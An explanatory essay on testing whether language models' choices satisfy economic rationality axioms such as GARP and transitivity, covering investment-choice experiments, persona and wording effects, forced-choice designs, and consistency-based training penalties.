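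Researchers asked twelve language models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10 per cent, and another with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. They read the logits of models that make them public, and estimated the same quantities for the others from repeated choices. All twelve models were risk-averse, though to different degrees. Their rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always rejected an investment that had both a lower expected return and a higher risk than another. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third investment that no sensible investor would pick.

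A preference can become stronger or weaker without changing the choice. Suppose a model picks the second of two investments 75 per cent of the time and the first 25 per cent, odds of 3 to 1. After we add a clearly worse third investment, it picks the second 64 per cent of the time, the first 32 per cent and the third 4 per cent. The odds between the original two have fallen to 2 to 1, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the second is still the most likely choice, so a model that always gave its most probable answer would choose it from both menus and satisfy alpha. Changing the order of the options or adding another would change such a model's choice only if it had been nearly indifferent.

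Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to show chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. A developer can therefore set this preference, at least for investments described in this way.

### Is a prompt a menu?

Experimenters usually give people one of the things they chose, but the tests on language models mostly collect what Mazeika and colleagues call stated preferences, which are answers to questions about what one would prefer. A model that answers "A" gives up nothing and doesn't receive what it chose, unlike a café customer who gives up tea to get coffee.

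Such answers may still predict behaviour, but that needs checking. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond the original questions, though the models were still answering in text rather than acting. Andrews also describes a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully account for their decisions.

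The researcher also decides which responses are allowed. A model can reply that the options are too different to compare, or refuse to answer, but Chen and colleagues told the model that it must answer every round and left refusals out of their analysis. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness by how likely a model is to answer with one of the permitted labels. This isn't completeness in the usual sense. Forcing a choice hides gaps in a model's preferences, since the model may always answer "A" or "B" without being able to rank the two.

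### One model, many roles

If we applied GARP to the combined receipts of two strangers, a violation would not show that either person was inconsistent. Language models raise a similar problem, because the same model can be prompted to answer as different people. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

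Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within the batch. The researcher has to choose the roles before seeing the answers. Otherwise she could treat every prompt as a new agent, and no agent could be inconsistent because each would have made only one choice.

Even when a model keeps the same role throughout, the role may affect how consistently it chooses. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling models to act as specialists, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, substantially reduced how well they satisfied GARP. The demographic roles in Chen and colleagues' experiment had no such effect, so a model's good score in one role is weak evidence of how consistent it would be in another.

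Wording raises the same question of whether to divide options or combine them. In a sample reply from the experiment with money today and in a month, GPT-3.5 put 75 points on today and 25 on next month. When the rates were reworded, it put 40 on today and 60 on next month. If wording isn't part of the options, the model chose two different bundles from the same budget, which violates WARP. The choices still satisfy GARP, because both bundles use exactly 100 points and the model could be indifferent between them. If wording is part of the options, the model faced two different sets of options and its choices don't conflict.

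Wording affects a model's answers, so someone who only wants to predict them should take it into account. Andrews is interested in whether a model chooses well, and he counts inconsistencies between paraphrases as violations. That seems right for an assistant that manages somebody's savings, because the saver has no reason to want different investments when a website quotes points per dollar instead of dollars per point.

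### Training on the axioms

An inconsistent assistant could cost its owner money. Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who observed in 2025 that people can exploit language models' inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences by offering bets and trades on which the models are sure to lose money. Andrews proposes using the axioms to measure these failures and to train models to avoid them. The researcher invents choice problems, collects the model's answers and calculates a penalty. No human has to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the answers are consistent with each other.

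For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. Suppose a model gives both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance. A bettor can sell it two bets for 30 cents each, one that pays 50 cents if it rains and one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. He collects 60 cents and pays out 50 whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.10. Linear programming can find the most profitable set of bets.

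For purchases, Andrews suggests a penalty of 1 − CCEI. The CCEI can miss a violation when there are ties, but he proves that this almost never happens if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model spends its whole budget. The proof also requires each answer to depend only on its own prices and income, not on earlier answers. He proposes a similar penalty for choices under uncertainty, based on Echenique and Saito's axiom.

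If a model's answers satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem implies that no other test of those answers can show that it isn't maximizing utility. But Andrews stresses that the utility function could be terrible, so developers would still need other ways to train and evaluate what a model pursues. For example, a shopping assistant that always spends half its owner's money on coffee and half on tea has a CCEI of 1, even if the owner drinks neither.
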